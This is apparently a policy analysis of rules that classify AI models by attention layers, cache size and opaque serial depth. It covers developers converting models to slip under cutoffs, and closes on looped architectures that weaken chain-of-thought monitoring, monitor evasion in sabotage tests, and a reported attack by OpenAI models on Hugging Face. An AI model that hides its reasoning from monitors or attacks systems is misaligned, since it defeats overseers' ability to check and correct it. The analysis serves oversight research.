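Kimi K3 needs the most memory on the short text and the second least on the long one. On short texts, fixed states make up most of the total, so a hybrid would appear to use a lot of attention. A comparison of attention should therefore leave out the fixed states or use a text long enough that they add little to the total.

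Sparse attention adds to the cache because its indexer stores its own keys. When Kimi K3 was converted to Kimi K3.1 Pro, each full-attention layer gained an indexer key of 128 numbers, and the cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token. Sparse attention also reduces the computation in the main attention step on long texts, so cache size can rise while attention's share of computation falls. If a rule left out indexer keys, the two Kimi models would count as having the same cache size.

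### Whether the limit should depend on model size

A small model can have a small cache because it has few or narrow layers. Raschka's gallery includes a 30-billion-parameter transformer from Sarvam with 19 GQA layers and a cache of 19 KiB per token. Kimi K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 27 KiB. A cutoff between these two values would classify Kimi K3 as using more softmax attention than the transformer, mainly because Kimi K3 is a much larger model.

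Dividing the cache by the number of active parameters doesn't solve this. It gives 0.20 KiB per billion active parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.22 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 0.26 for Kimi K3, 2.4 for Qwen3.6-27B and 3.4 for Mistral Small 4. The all-attention models are now at both ends of the list, with the hybrids between them. A developer could also lower the ratio by activating more experts, as with attention's share of computation.

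A regulator could instead compare each model's cache with that of a reference version of the same model. If the reference uses the model's own kind of attention in every mixing layer, the ratio equals the attention layer share. Jamba's 16 KiB, for example, is an eighth of the 128 KiB it would need with attention in all 32 layers, so measuring the cache gives the same result as counting layers. If the reference also gives every query head its own keys and values, it needs 512 KiB, and Jamba's ratio drops to 3.1 per cent. But Mistral 7B, an ordinary transformer of the same width and depth, would then score 25 per cent because it uses GQA.

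### Measuring the cache on a running system

Cache size is useful mainly because an inspector can check it on a running system without relying on the developer's description. Published descriptions can conflict. For the smaller MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi lists 8 key-value heads in the full-attention layers and 4 in the windowed ones, but Raschka, who checks his figures against the configuration files, gives the reverse. The cache would grow by 45 KiB per token under Xiaomi's description and 22.5 KiB under Raschka's.

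The inspector could settle such a question with the same two-length test used for operations, dividing the increase in memory by the number of added tokens. Model weights, fixed states and full windows cancel out. Between 32,768 and 262,144 tokens, Kimi K3's cache should grow by 229,376 × 27 KiB, or 5.9 GiB. A much larger increase would mean that the model has undeclared attention layers or stores its cache less compactly.

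The inspector would need access to the serving software as well as the chip. Serving programs such as vLLM reserve memory for the cache when they start, so the chip's total memory use may not change as the text grows. The launch command in Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B Eagle*, for example, lets vLLM use 80 per cent of a chip's memory. The inspector would have to read how much of the reserved space each request occupies. Paged attention, a common way to divide this space into blocks, reduces waste, but Raschka explains that it does not change how much cache a given text needs.

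Even an accurate measurement of cache size depends on the software as well as the model. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* says the company first served these models with a version of the program SGLang that stored every token even in windowed layers. Xiaomi then gave windowed and full-attention layers separate memory pools and discarded tokens that had left the window, which it estimates increased the cache's effective capacity about sevenfold. For MiMo-V2.5-Pro, measured cache growth would have been about 350 KiB per token before the change and 50 KiB after it, although the model's weights were the same.

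Other software choices have similar effects. Raschka calculates that NVIDIA's looped 4-billion-parameter model needs 224 KiB of cache per token when each pass through the repeated layers has its own cache, and 144 KiB when an optional setting shares one cache between passes. Both figures assume that windowed layers keep every token. If a program stored Kimi K3's MLA keys and values in expanded form, they would take 24 × 96 × (192 + 128) × 2 bytes, or 1,440 KiB per token, about 53 times the compact figure.

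Software can also move or recompute part of the cache. Xiaomi keeps caches in the chip's own memory, the host computer's memory and a distributed store that includes disks. DeepSeek distinguishes between the runtime cache, which a model needs while it generates text, and the persistent cache, which the operator saves so that later requests with the same beginning can reuse it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash doesn't save its window caches to disk. When a request resumes, the software approximately rebuilds them by reprocessing the latest window of tokens. This reduces the model's persistent cache to about an eighth the size of DeepSeek V4 Flash's, while its runtime cache is a quarter the size. A limit on stored bytes would therefore have to specify which cache it covers, and an operator could meet some limits by doing more computation.

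### What a small cache says about a model

A small cache is weak evidence of poor recall. Jelassi and colleagues proved that copying random text requires a minimum amount of memory, which is about 17 bits per token for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's vocabulary of 129,280 tokens. The model's cache grows by 890 bytes (7,120 bits) per token, roughly 420 times that minimum. The proof therefore doesn't rule out copying long texts with a cache this small. Whether the model can do so depends on what it has learned to store and retrieve.

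Cache size is also a poor guide to how familiar a model is. Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size but leaves every layer and attention head in place, so most existing interpretability work would still apply. Replacing half of a transformer's attention layers with fixed-state layers would also halve the cache, but researchers would have to repeat much of that work. A rule meant to keep models familiar should distinguish between these two changes, which a limit on cache size cannot do.

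The measure's dependence on software is partly an advantage for a rule meant to limit efficiency gains. When Xiaomi stopped storing unnecessary tokens, it could spread the model's experts over half as many chips, and it reports an improvement of about 40 per cent in end-to-end performance. A rule based only on the model's design would miss that gain. But a company other than the developer may operate an open-weight model, and it can change the software after release. A limit on the measured cache would therefore have to apply to each operator. A limit on the cache calculated at 16 bits could apply to the developer, but it would ignore savings from lower precision and better software.

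## Fitting a model under a cutoff, and rules written to prevent it

A developer can also change the attention layers of a model after training it. Converting a trained transformer into a hybrid takes a tiny fraction of the text used to train the original. A model could therefore pass a safety review in one class, and the developer could convert it to another before releasing it.

### Converting a trained transformer

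Most conversions use distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to reproduce the output of an existing one, the teacher. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, replaced softmax layers with Gated DeltaNet layers in two stages:

1. Each new layer started with the query, key, value and output matrices of the layer it replaced. Training on 100 million tokens then adjusted only the new layers, until their output was close to that of the originals.
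2. The whole student trained on another 600 million tokens to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token.

The second stage minimizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher gives the possible next tokens probabilities pᵢ and the student gives them qᵢ, the divergence is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the two sets match exactly. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A student that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of 0.23, and one that gives 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.04.

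Li and colleagues used the same quantity to decide which softmax layers to keep. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 94 million ways to choose 9 layers out of 36. Instead, they started with all the layers converted. For each layer separately, they restored only that layer to softmax, repeated the two training stages and recorded the remaining divergence. They then kept the softmax layers that brought the student closest to the teacher and trained the resulting hybrid.

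The table gives the students' scores on RULER, the long-text recall test, for two teachers with about 3 billion parameters each.

| Softmax layers kept | Student of Qwen2.5-3B | Student of Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.662 | 0.573 |
| 25% | 0.863 | 0.754 |
| 33% | 0.873 | 0.812 |
| 50% | 0.906 | 0.862 |

Recall improved with every increase in the share of softmax layers, but most of the Qwen student's gain came between 12.5 and 25 per cent. On short common-sense tests, a student with one softmax layer came close to the teacher. An inspector who tested a converted model only on short questions could therefore miss a large loss of recall.

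The choice of layers mattered as much as their number. With 25 per cent softmax layers, the Qwen student scored 0.863 with the layers that Li and colleagues selected, 0.690 with evenly spaced layers and 0.442 with the worst selection method. All three students would have the same attention layer share. Li and colleagues also tested a student with GLA, a different fixed-state layer, at 25 per cent. It scored 0.692 with the layers selected for GLA and 0.841 with those selected for Gated DeltaNet, although the two selections shared about six of nine layers.

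Larger models lost less in the conversion. With a quarter of the softmax layers left, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 0.858, compared with its teacher's 0.945. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.541, compared with its teacher's 0.874.

Tan and colleagues applied HydraHead, their head-by-head method, to Qwen3-1.7B and kept full attention in a quarter of the heads. They ranked the heads using 40 pairs of prompts and no training, and their standard conversion then used about 2.3 billion training tokens. On texts of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, beyond the original model's limit of 32,000, the converted model found a single hidden item 87.5 per cent of the time. The best hybrid converted layer by layer reached 85.0 per cent with the same training. On difficult reasoning tests, HydraHead averaged 31.0 per cent, compared with at most 19.8 per cent for the layer-by-layer hybrids.

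A longer conversion with 15 billion tokens improved retrieval at 512,000 tokens by more than 69 per cent over the original model. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the original model was not meant for such long texts. The converted model also came close to a Qwen3.5 model of similar size, which can process 256,000 tokens without any extension.

HydraHead also shows that a converted model's share of heads with full attention can differ from the share of the original cache it keeps. A quarter of its heads use full attention, but at 16,000 tokens its cache is 35 per cent of the original model's. This is probably because of grouped-query attention, where the model has to keep the keys and values for a whole group if even one query head in it keeps full attention.

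### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI changed the attention layers of a much larger model, Kimi K3, after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. It released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers but switches the 24 full-attention layers to sparse attention, which selects up to 2,048 tokens per query.

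Moonshot built the model by training K3 further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on tasks from hundreds of fields. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Moonshot also replaced the attention layers so that long contexts would take fewer resources to process.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing layers with any softmax attention | 25.8% | 25.8% |
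| Mixing layers with full attention | 25.8% | 0% |
| Attention FLOP share at 131,072 tokens | 48% | 12% |
| Cache per token | 27 KiB | 33 KiB |

The FLOP shares assume expanded keys. At that length, attention in K3 takes about 193 billion operations per generated token. In K3.1 Pro, it takes 26 billion to select tokens and 3 billion to attend to them. This one change therefore left one of the four measures unchanged, reduced two and increased the other. K3 would have met a rule requiring full attention in a fifth of mixing layers, but K3.1 Pro, released 100 days later, would not have.

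The change did not obviously harm the model. In Moonshot's own tests, the score on long programming tasks rose from 55.95 to 61.2 per cent and the rate of invented answers fell from 23.4 to 8.3 per cent, but news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that nobody had checked these results independently. In Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, K3.1 Pro was 5.1 per cent better than the average model and K3 only 0.9 per cent better, according to ITHome. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the new attention layers, because the additional training could account for all of the improvement.

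### The cost of changing class

*Motif 3* (2026) describes full pre-training at a typical scale, with a 314-billion-parameter transformer trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens. Raschka reports that another project retrained the Nemotron 3 Nano architecture from scratch on 26.68 trillion tokens.

| Training | Tokens | Compared with Motif 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one conversion with the layers already chosen | 0.7 billion | 0.006% |
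| Tan and colleagues, standard conversion | 2.3 billion | 0.02% |
| Li and colleagues, choosing the layers | 5–6 billion | 0.04–0.05% |
| Tan and colleagues, longer conversion | 15 billion | 0.12% |
| Motif 3, pre-training | 12.5 trillion | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano architecture, retrained | 26.68 trillion | 213% |

Distillation takes roughly a third more computation per token than ordinary training if the teacher is as large as the student, because the teacher has to process the text too. Even then, the longest conversion in the table would take less than 0.2 per cent of the computation needed to pre-train the same model on 12.5 trillion tokens.

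These percentages may not hold for the largest models. The conversions to fixed-state layers used teachers with at most 7 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro kept its fixed-state layers unchanged. A company would also want to repeat its other training and testing after a conversion. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, the longest conversion would still take less training than starting again.

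A rule that classified models only when pre-training began would therefore be easy to get around. A developer could train a transformer, have it approved as familiar, and then convert most of its softmax attention layers to another type. If the rule was meant to limit efficiency gains, the developer could train the permitted slow model first and make it efficient afterwards. The regulator would need to classify the released weights and reclassify them after any change to the mixing layers.

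### AI chips designed to an export limit

United States export controls on AI chips show how a company can respond to published technical cutoffs. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The rule applied to chips with both a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips and a performance score of at least 4,800. The score was calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

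Nvidia's A100 chip reached both limits. A month later, Reuters reported that Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing speed but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

| Chip | Performance score | Transfer rate | Score per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
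| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 2.9 |

BIS revised the rule on October 17, 2023. It dropped the transfer rate, so a score of 4,800 alone was now enough to restrict a data-centre chip, and the A800 became subject to the controls. BIS also added a cutoff for performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many small chips that each stayed under the limit. Exporters of somewhat weaker chips had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether they needed a licence.

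The H20, which Nvidia then developed for China, fell just below the middle category. That category started at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20's score was 1.3 per cent below 2,400, and its density was about 9 per cent below 3.2. Neither cutoff covered memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than that of the far more powerful H100, which helps when a model generates text.

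In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory speed or transfer rate. The company expected charges of up to 5.5 billion dollars. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

Nvidia complied with the published text each time, and the controls had some effect, since the H20's performance score was less than half the A100's. But the history is discouraging for an attention cutoff. BIS took a year to deal with the A800 and another 18 months to deal with the H20, and each time Nvidia exploited a property that the rule measured badly or not at all. Converting a model takes far less time than designing and manufacturing a chip, so a regulator of model architectures would have less time to react.

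### Cutoffs on training computation

Several laws use a single number to select AI models for closer regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

A large mixture-of-experts model can stay well below such cutoffs. Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active for each token. It was pre-trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, so by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 6 × 13 billion × 12.5 trillion, or 10²⁴, operations. That is about a tenth of the European cutoff.

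How a rule treats later changes matters more for conversions. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The longest conversion in the table above would fall below that threshold by a factor of roughly 200. California's law adds the computation for later changes to that of the original training, so a converted model remains covered if the original model was. An attention rule could likewise treat a converted model as a continuation of the original, with a duty to report the new layers.

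A very low cutoff could cover some conversions directly. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would require approval starting at 10²² operations. Converting a model of Kimi K3's size with 15 billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations, including the teacher model's computation, which is just above the cutoff. With 0.7 billion tokens, the conversion would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations and would not need approval.

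### Ways to tighten the rule

BIS restricted a chip only if it reached both cutoffs, so Nvidia could avoid the controls with the A800 by lowering just one number. An attention rule would have the same weakness if meeting any one of three cutoffs were enough to count as attention-based, because a developer could raise whichever measure was easiest. Requiring all three would make evasion harder, but it would also reject ordinary transformers with compact caches, such as Mistral Small 4.

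One-head layers can inflate a layer count. A rule could prevent this by counting only attention layers that meet a minimum width, such as half the average width of the model's fixed-state layers, but this would introduce another cutoff. Nemotron 3 Ultra's attention layers are exactly half as wide as its Mamba-2 layers, so all 12 would count with a minimum of 50 per cent and none with a minimum of 51. Weighting layers by width is better because it avoids this jump.

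Regulators could also treat models in a band around the cutoff as uncertain and review them individually, so that one leftover layer would not decide a model's class. BIS's middle category worked in a similar way, but designers can aim for the lower edge of a band too, as the H20 shows. The reviewers' workload would depend on where the band was. A band around 25 per cent would include many models, because so many developers have settled on three fixed-state layers per attention layer. Besides the Kimi, Qwen and GLM models, Raschka lists a 250-billion-parameter hybrid from Upstage with 12 attention layers out of 48, and several fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Kimi models that keep the original layers.

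Fixing the test context at, say, 131,072 tokens would prevent developers from lowering attention's share of computation by declaring a shorter limit, but they could still design for the test. A sparse layer that selected up to 131,072 tokens would behave exactly like full attention during the test, yet attend to only an eighth of the text at 1,048,576 tokens. A second test at a length that the regulator chose later would expose this. The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Motif 3's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can merge several words into one token. *Motif 3* estimates that its 12.5 trillion training tokens correspond to more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers it considered. At the same number of tokens, such a model would process about a fifth more text than its competitors, so comparing cache per token would understate its memory efficiency.

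A purpose clause would disregard any design feature adopted mainly to cross a cutoff. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo expressed the same idea in December 2023, when she said that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit, she would control the new chip the next day. Such a clause would cover tricks that nobody had foreseen. Purpose would be hard to prove, though, because almost every change that moves a model across a cutoff also has an ordinary engineering reason. Moonshot's switch to sparse attention reduced the computation needed for long contexts, as did its use of fewer query heads in Kimi K2. Intent might be easier to prove when an AI system designs the model, provided that the developer keeps the instructions given to the system. If those instructions set the legal cutoff as a target, the purpose is clear. A vague clause would also lose some of the specificity that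 Mark and Scher expect courts to value.

Someone would have to interpret terms such as "attention layer" as designs change, and a standing technical body could do this faster than a legislature. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has comparable powers to adjust the computation cutoff and to designate a model that falls below it. The draft treaty discussed earlier would also give an international body the power to interpret its terms. Such discretion can make decisions hard to predict, as in the H20 case. The government imposed a licence requirement by notifying one company, then signalled three months later that it would grant the licences, and no one could have predicted either decision from the published cutoffs. A body with this much discretion would need to publish its reasons and allow appeals, which would slow it somewhat.

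The last option is a list of approved configurations, each giving the type, size and order of every mixing layer. Any other arrangement would need a review before release. A list would handle AI-designed successors better than a numerical cutoff, because an automated search can easily produce thousands of designs that just satisfy a formula, but none of them would be on the list. Fine-tuned models would add little work. The Nous Research version of Qwen3.8-27B, for example, keeps the original's 16 attention and 48 Gated DeltaNet layers, so one entry would cover both.

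The list would slow down everyone else. Raschka's gallery contains 11 models dated between November 2 and 23, 2026, many with new arrangements. Large companies could afford repeated reviews more easily than universities or small firms, and they might lobby to keep competitors' designs off the list. An entry also describes only the architecture, and two models with identical layers can behave very differently if their developers trained them on different data or for different purposes.

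### Qwen3.5 under a combined rule

In the largest Qwen3.5 model, each of the 15 attention layers has 32 query heads and two key-value heads of 256 entries, and the model uses 17 billion parameters for each token. Suppose that a model counts as attention-based only if it meets three conditions:

- At least 25 per cent of its mixing layers can attend to any earlier token and give it a separate weight. Attention layers less than half as wide as the average fixed-state layer do not count.
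- Attention takes at least 40 per cent of the computation for generating a token at a context of 131,072 tokens, with MLA keys expanded and the selection in sparse layers included.
- The cache grows by at least 25 KiB per token at 16 bits.

Qwen3.5 meets the first condition exactly. At the test length, its attention layers take 4 × 131,072 × 8,192 × 15 = 64.4 billion operations and the rest of the model takes 34 billion, so attention's share is 65 per cent. The cache grows by 15 × 2 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 30,720 bytes, or 30 KiB, per token. The table compares Qwen3.5 with other models, including the 8-billion-parameter transformer from the comparison with Jamba.

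| Model | Layers | Computation | Cache per token | Meets all three | Meets at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter transformer | 100% | 81% | 128 KiB | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 25.0% | 65% | 30 KiB | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 25.8% | 48% | 27 KiB | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.0% | 78% | 20 KiB | No | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.8% | 12% | 33 KiB | No | Yes |
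| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 20.0% | 32% | 12 KiB | No | No |
| Jamba | 12.5% | 26% | 16 KiB | No | No |

Qwen3.5 would be classified as familiar, even though Zeng and colleagues found a new lookup mechanism in this model family. Its developer could also move all 15 attention layers to the end of the stack, or replace every Gated DeltaNet layer with a new fixed-state layer of the same size. Either change would require new interpretability work without altering any of the three numbers.

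The rule would reject several models for reasons unrelated to familiarity. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B repeats the same pattern of layers as Qwen3.5 and fails only because it is smaller and has fewer attention layers to store keys and values. Two transformers also fail, Mistral Small 4 because of its cache and MiMo-V2.5 because of the share of its layers that can reach distant tokens. Qwen3.5 would fail too if it had one more fixed-state layer.

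Some of these results would be corrected by a grey band, in which reviewers examined every model within a fifth of any cutoff. For layers, the band would run from 20 to 30 per cent. Kimi K3, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5, with or without the extra layer, would go to review, and Mistral Small 4 would too because of its cache. Almost every other hybrid with three fixed-state layers per attention layer would also go to review. This is the most common kind of hybrid, so the cutoff alone would classify few of these models.

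A developer could still avoid the review by going above the band. Replacing five of Qwen3.5's fixed-state layers with attention would raise the layer share to 33.3 per cent, attention's share of computation to about 72 per cent and the cache to 40 KiB. The model would then pass without review, even if its other 40 mixing layers were of a kind that nobody had studied. It would need a third more cache and a third more attention computation on long texts, which a developer in a hurry might accept.

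The list of configurations suits a rule about familiarity better than the three numbers do. A regulator could review each model that contains fixed-state layers once, then add its configuration to the list. Moving Qwen3.5's attention layers, adding five more or introducing a new fixed-state layer would each require a new review, but Mistral Small 4 and MiMo-V2.5 would not need one. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need another review because 24 of its layers had changed type. A list limited to mixing layers would still miss changes elsewhere, such as a new mixture of experts or a group of layers that runs twice.

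## Measuring hidden reasoning depth instead of attention

A list of approved mixing layers doesn't limit how often a model runs them. This is a serious gap in a rule against hidden reasoning, because repeating layers gives a model more steps of computation between written words. Two groups of researchers have proposed counting those steps directly.

### Opaque serial depth

A model that writes out a chain of thought produces one token with each pass through its layers, and the next pass reads that token. Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A calculation that needs more steps than one pass allows has to go through the written text, where a monitor can read it.

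Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat a model's computation as a circuit of gates that each perform a simple operation, such as adding two numbers. Some points in the circuit, usually the tokens, count as interpretable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of gates that doesn't pass through an interpretable point. Operations that can run in parallel count as one step, so the measure distinguishes long reasoning from large computation.

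Their small example is a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, for a depth of 2.
2. The second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them in pairs (2) and sets negative results to zero (1), for a depth of 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them (2), for a depth of 3.

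The total is 9. Adding n numbers in pairs takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, so doubling a layer's width adds only one round to each sum.

The formal definition of hidden reasoning depth uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the model. The circuit's size must be at most polynomial in the number of parameters, which rules out a giant lookup table. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit in practice, but any correct circuit gives an upper bound on the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 transformers and wrote a program that finds looser bounds in seconds.

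| Gemma 3 model | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| 4 billion | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| 12 billion | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| 27 billion | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Context length has little effect on depth, and doubling it adds only 20, or about 0.2 per cent, for the largest model. The number of layers has a much larger effect. The program gave a depth of only 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts transformer with about as many active parameters as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. That model has 28 layers, and its experts run in parallel.

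### What counts as readable text

The result depends on which points count as interpretable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a stricter standard in September 2026. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, later set it out in full. A model's output counts as a readable bottleneck if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce that output by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
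- Virtually every possible output has a meaning from that training, or one that people assigned to it individually, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- The developer has not changed the model so that the tokens stand for some other type of data.

Training must also not backpropagate gradients through a token from the layers that read it. Those gradients would adjust the token to suit those layers, regardless of what it means in ordinary language.

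COCONUT, a method from Meta, fails the second condition because the model feeds its final vector back into its first layer instead of choosing a word. A method that adds invented tokens to the vocabulary fails too. The third condition rules out training one network to write a model's internal vectors as long passages of text and another to turn the text back into vectors. Everything would pass through words, but the words would only encode the vectors.

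A developer can check these conditions before training from the architecture, the training plan and how they intend to run the model. The standard therefore doesn't account for what training does to the text, so a chain of thought that reinforcement learning turns into gibberish still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a measure that depended on legibility could not guide decisions about which models to train. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest a more direct test, in which people try to answer questions about a model's reasoning from the tokens alone, but it requires a trained model.

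Sheffield and colleagues allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values, which makes circuits shallower. Their estimate for a standard transformer is

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, here counting attention and its feed-forward network together, d the model's width and S the context length. The brackets mean rounding up. For the 8-billion-parameter transformer used in earlier comparisons, with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens, this gives 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624.

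### Hybrids and looped transformers

Fixed-state layers seem to undermine the argument because they pass an unreadable state from each token to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that in a network with general recurrent layers, the longest opaque chain grows in proportion to the number of tokens. At 131,072 tokens, it would have more than 131,072 steps.

Mamba and DeltaNet layers avoid this because their updates are simple enough to combine before the state is known. Each update multiplies the state by one quantity and adds another, and neither quantity depends on the state. Suppose one token halves the state and adds 3, and the next halves it and adds 5. Together they divide the state by four and add 6.5, whatever the state was. Software can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so eight updates take three rounds and 131,072 take 17.

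For Mamba-2, each round takes about two levels of gates. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention require matrix multiplication, which takes about nine levels per round with 128 entries per key, or 153 levels for 17 rounds. Sheffield and colleagues therefore describe the extra depth of DeltaNet models as moderate and that of Mamba models as somewhat smaller.

Opaque serial depth is a property of the function a model computes, so it does not increase when software runs these layers token by token to generate text. If a shallow circuit gives the same answers as a layer, that layer cannot solve problems that need a deep circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the theoretical minimum may not suit every practical case, and suggest that decision-makers might consider only circuits that experts judge reasonable. The parallel form of these layers should qualify, since training software already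 processes many tokens at once.

The next table shows the formula's results for variants of the same 32-layer transformer. The hybrid's figure is a rough upper estimate that adds 153 levels for each of its 24 Gated DeltaNet layers.

| Design | Attention layer share | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 2,624 |
| Hybrid with 8 attention and 24 Gated DeltaNet layers | 25% | Up to about 6,300 |
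| Transformer that runs all its layers 4 times per token | 100% | About 10,500 |
| Transformer that runs all its layers 16 times per token | 100% | About 42,000 |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors for 1,000 steps | 100% | About 2.6 million |

An attention cutoff of 30 per cent would flag only the hybrid and pass the last design, even though the last design has a thousand times the opaque depth of the original transformer.

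Kimi K3 fits the same pattern. Sheffield and colleagues put every open reasoning model at a depth of 17,000 or less. By their formula, an ordinary transformer with K3's 93 mixing layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 1,048,576 tokens would have a depth of about 8,300. K3 is therefore at most about twice as deep as such a transformer. Sheffield and colleagues consider this somewhat concerning, but probably less so than reaching the same depth by stacking more layers.

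The depth that looping adds varies widely. Repeating the middle layers makes GLM-5.4 about a third deeper than it would be if every layer ran once. A model that ran its whole stack dozens of times would be far deeper than any open model today.

How a looped model stores its KV cache can affect its hidden reasoning depth even more than the number of loops does. In an ordinary transformer, a layer reads only the keys and values it produced for earlier tokens. If all passes through a loop share one cache, an early pass on a new token can read what a late pass computed for an old one. Information can then travel from late layers back to early ones at every token without becoming text. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post by MBaert, points out that limiting the loops per token might then not limit the depth of a whole answer. Sheffield and colleagues agree that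 depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

NVIDIA's looped 4-billion-parameter model has an optional setting that shares one cache between passes. If the shared cache keeps the results of late passes, an operator who turns on the setting to save memory could also greatly increase the model's opaque depth. The proportion of attention layers would stay the same, and the smaller cache would make the model appear to use less attention.

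### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also called looping, in its GPT-6 Astra model. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) collected reactions for Fortune. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI appeared to have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the design "potentially reckless" and noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, argued that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

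Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture. According to Kahn, Pachocki promised to share more details later.

If Pachocki's figure is right, it answers the strongest version of the charge. The kind of looped model that The Information described still writes a token after each set of loops, so it keeps a chain of thought, whereas Kahn describes looped models as if only their final answer were readable. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis, guesses that Astra runs three or four loops and argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that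 runs once.

A factor of two is still a large increase. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling raises depth by about 22 per cent a year, so doubling would take three to four years. They also think that OpenAI's previous models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. They note that OpenAI found in its safety report that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. Extra depth or changes in training could explain this, but the public evidence does not settle which.

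Estimates of the effect of additional depth are just as uncertain. In experiments cited in the analysis of Astra, 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks that a model could complete without a chain of thought. At that rate, twice as many layers would make those tasks about six times as long. According to the analysis, the number is unreliable, and loops probably help less than extra layers. The analysis also includes Joey Yudelson's estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors in a sabotage test.

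Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Pachocki's statement leaves room for a model whose depth OpenAI could easily increase. He asked three questions:

1. Could OpenAI run Astra with many more loops, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and get better results?
2. Is Astra unusually good at reasoning within a single pass, or at evading a monitor?
3. Does the design make it natural to add much more depth in a future model?

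Research on looped models gives a mixed answer to the third question. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 afterwards. The largest looped model in the literature the analysis covers has 20 billion parameters and uses only two loops. Hundreds of loops may not be worth the computation, but the analysis found no direct test of this at the scale of frontier models.

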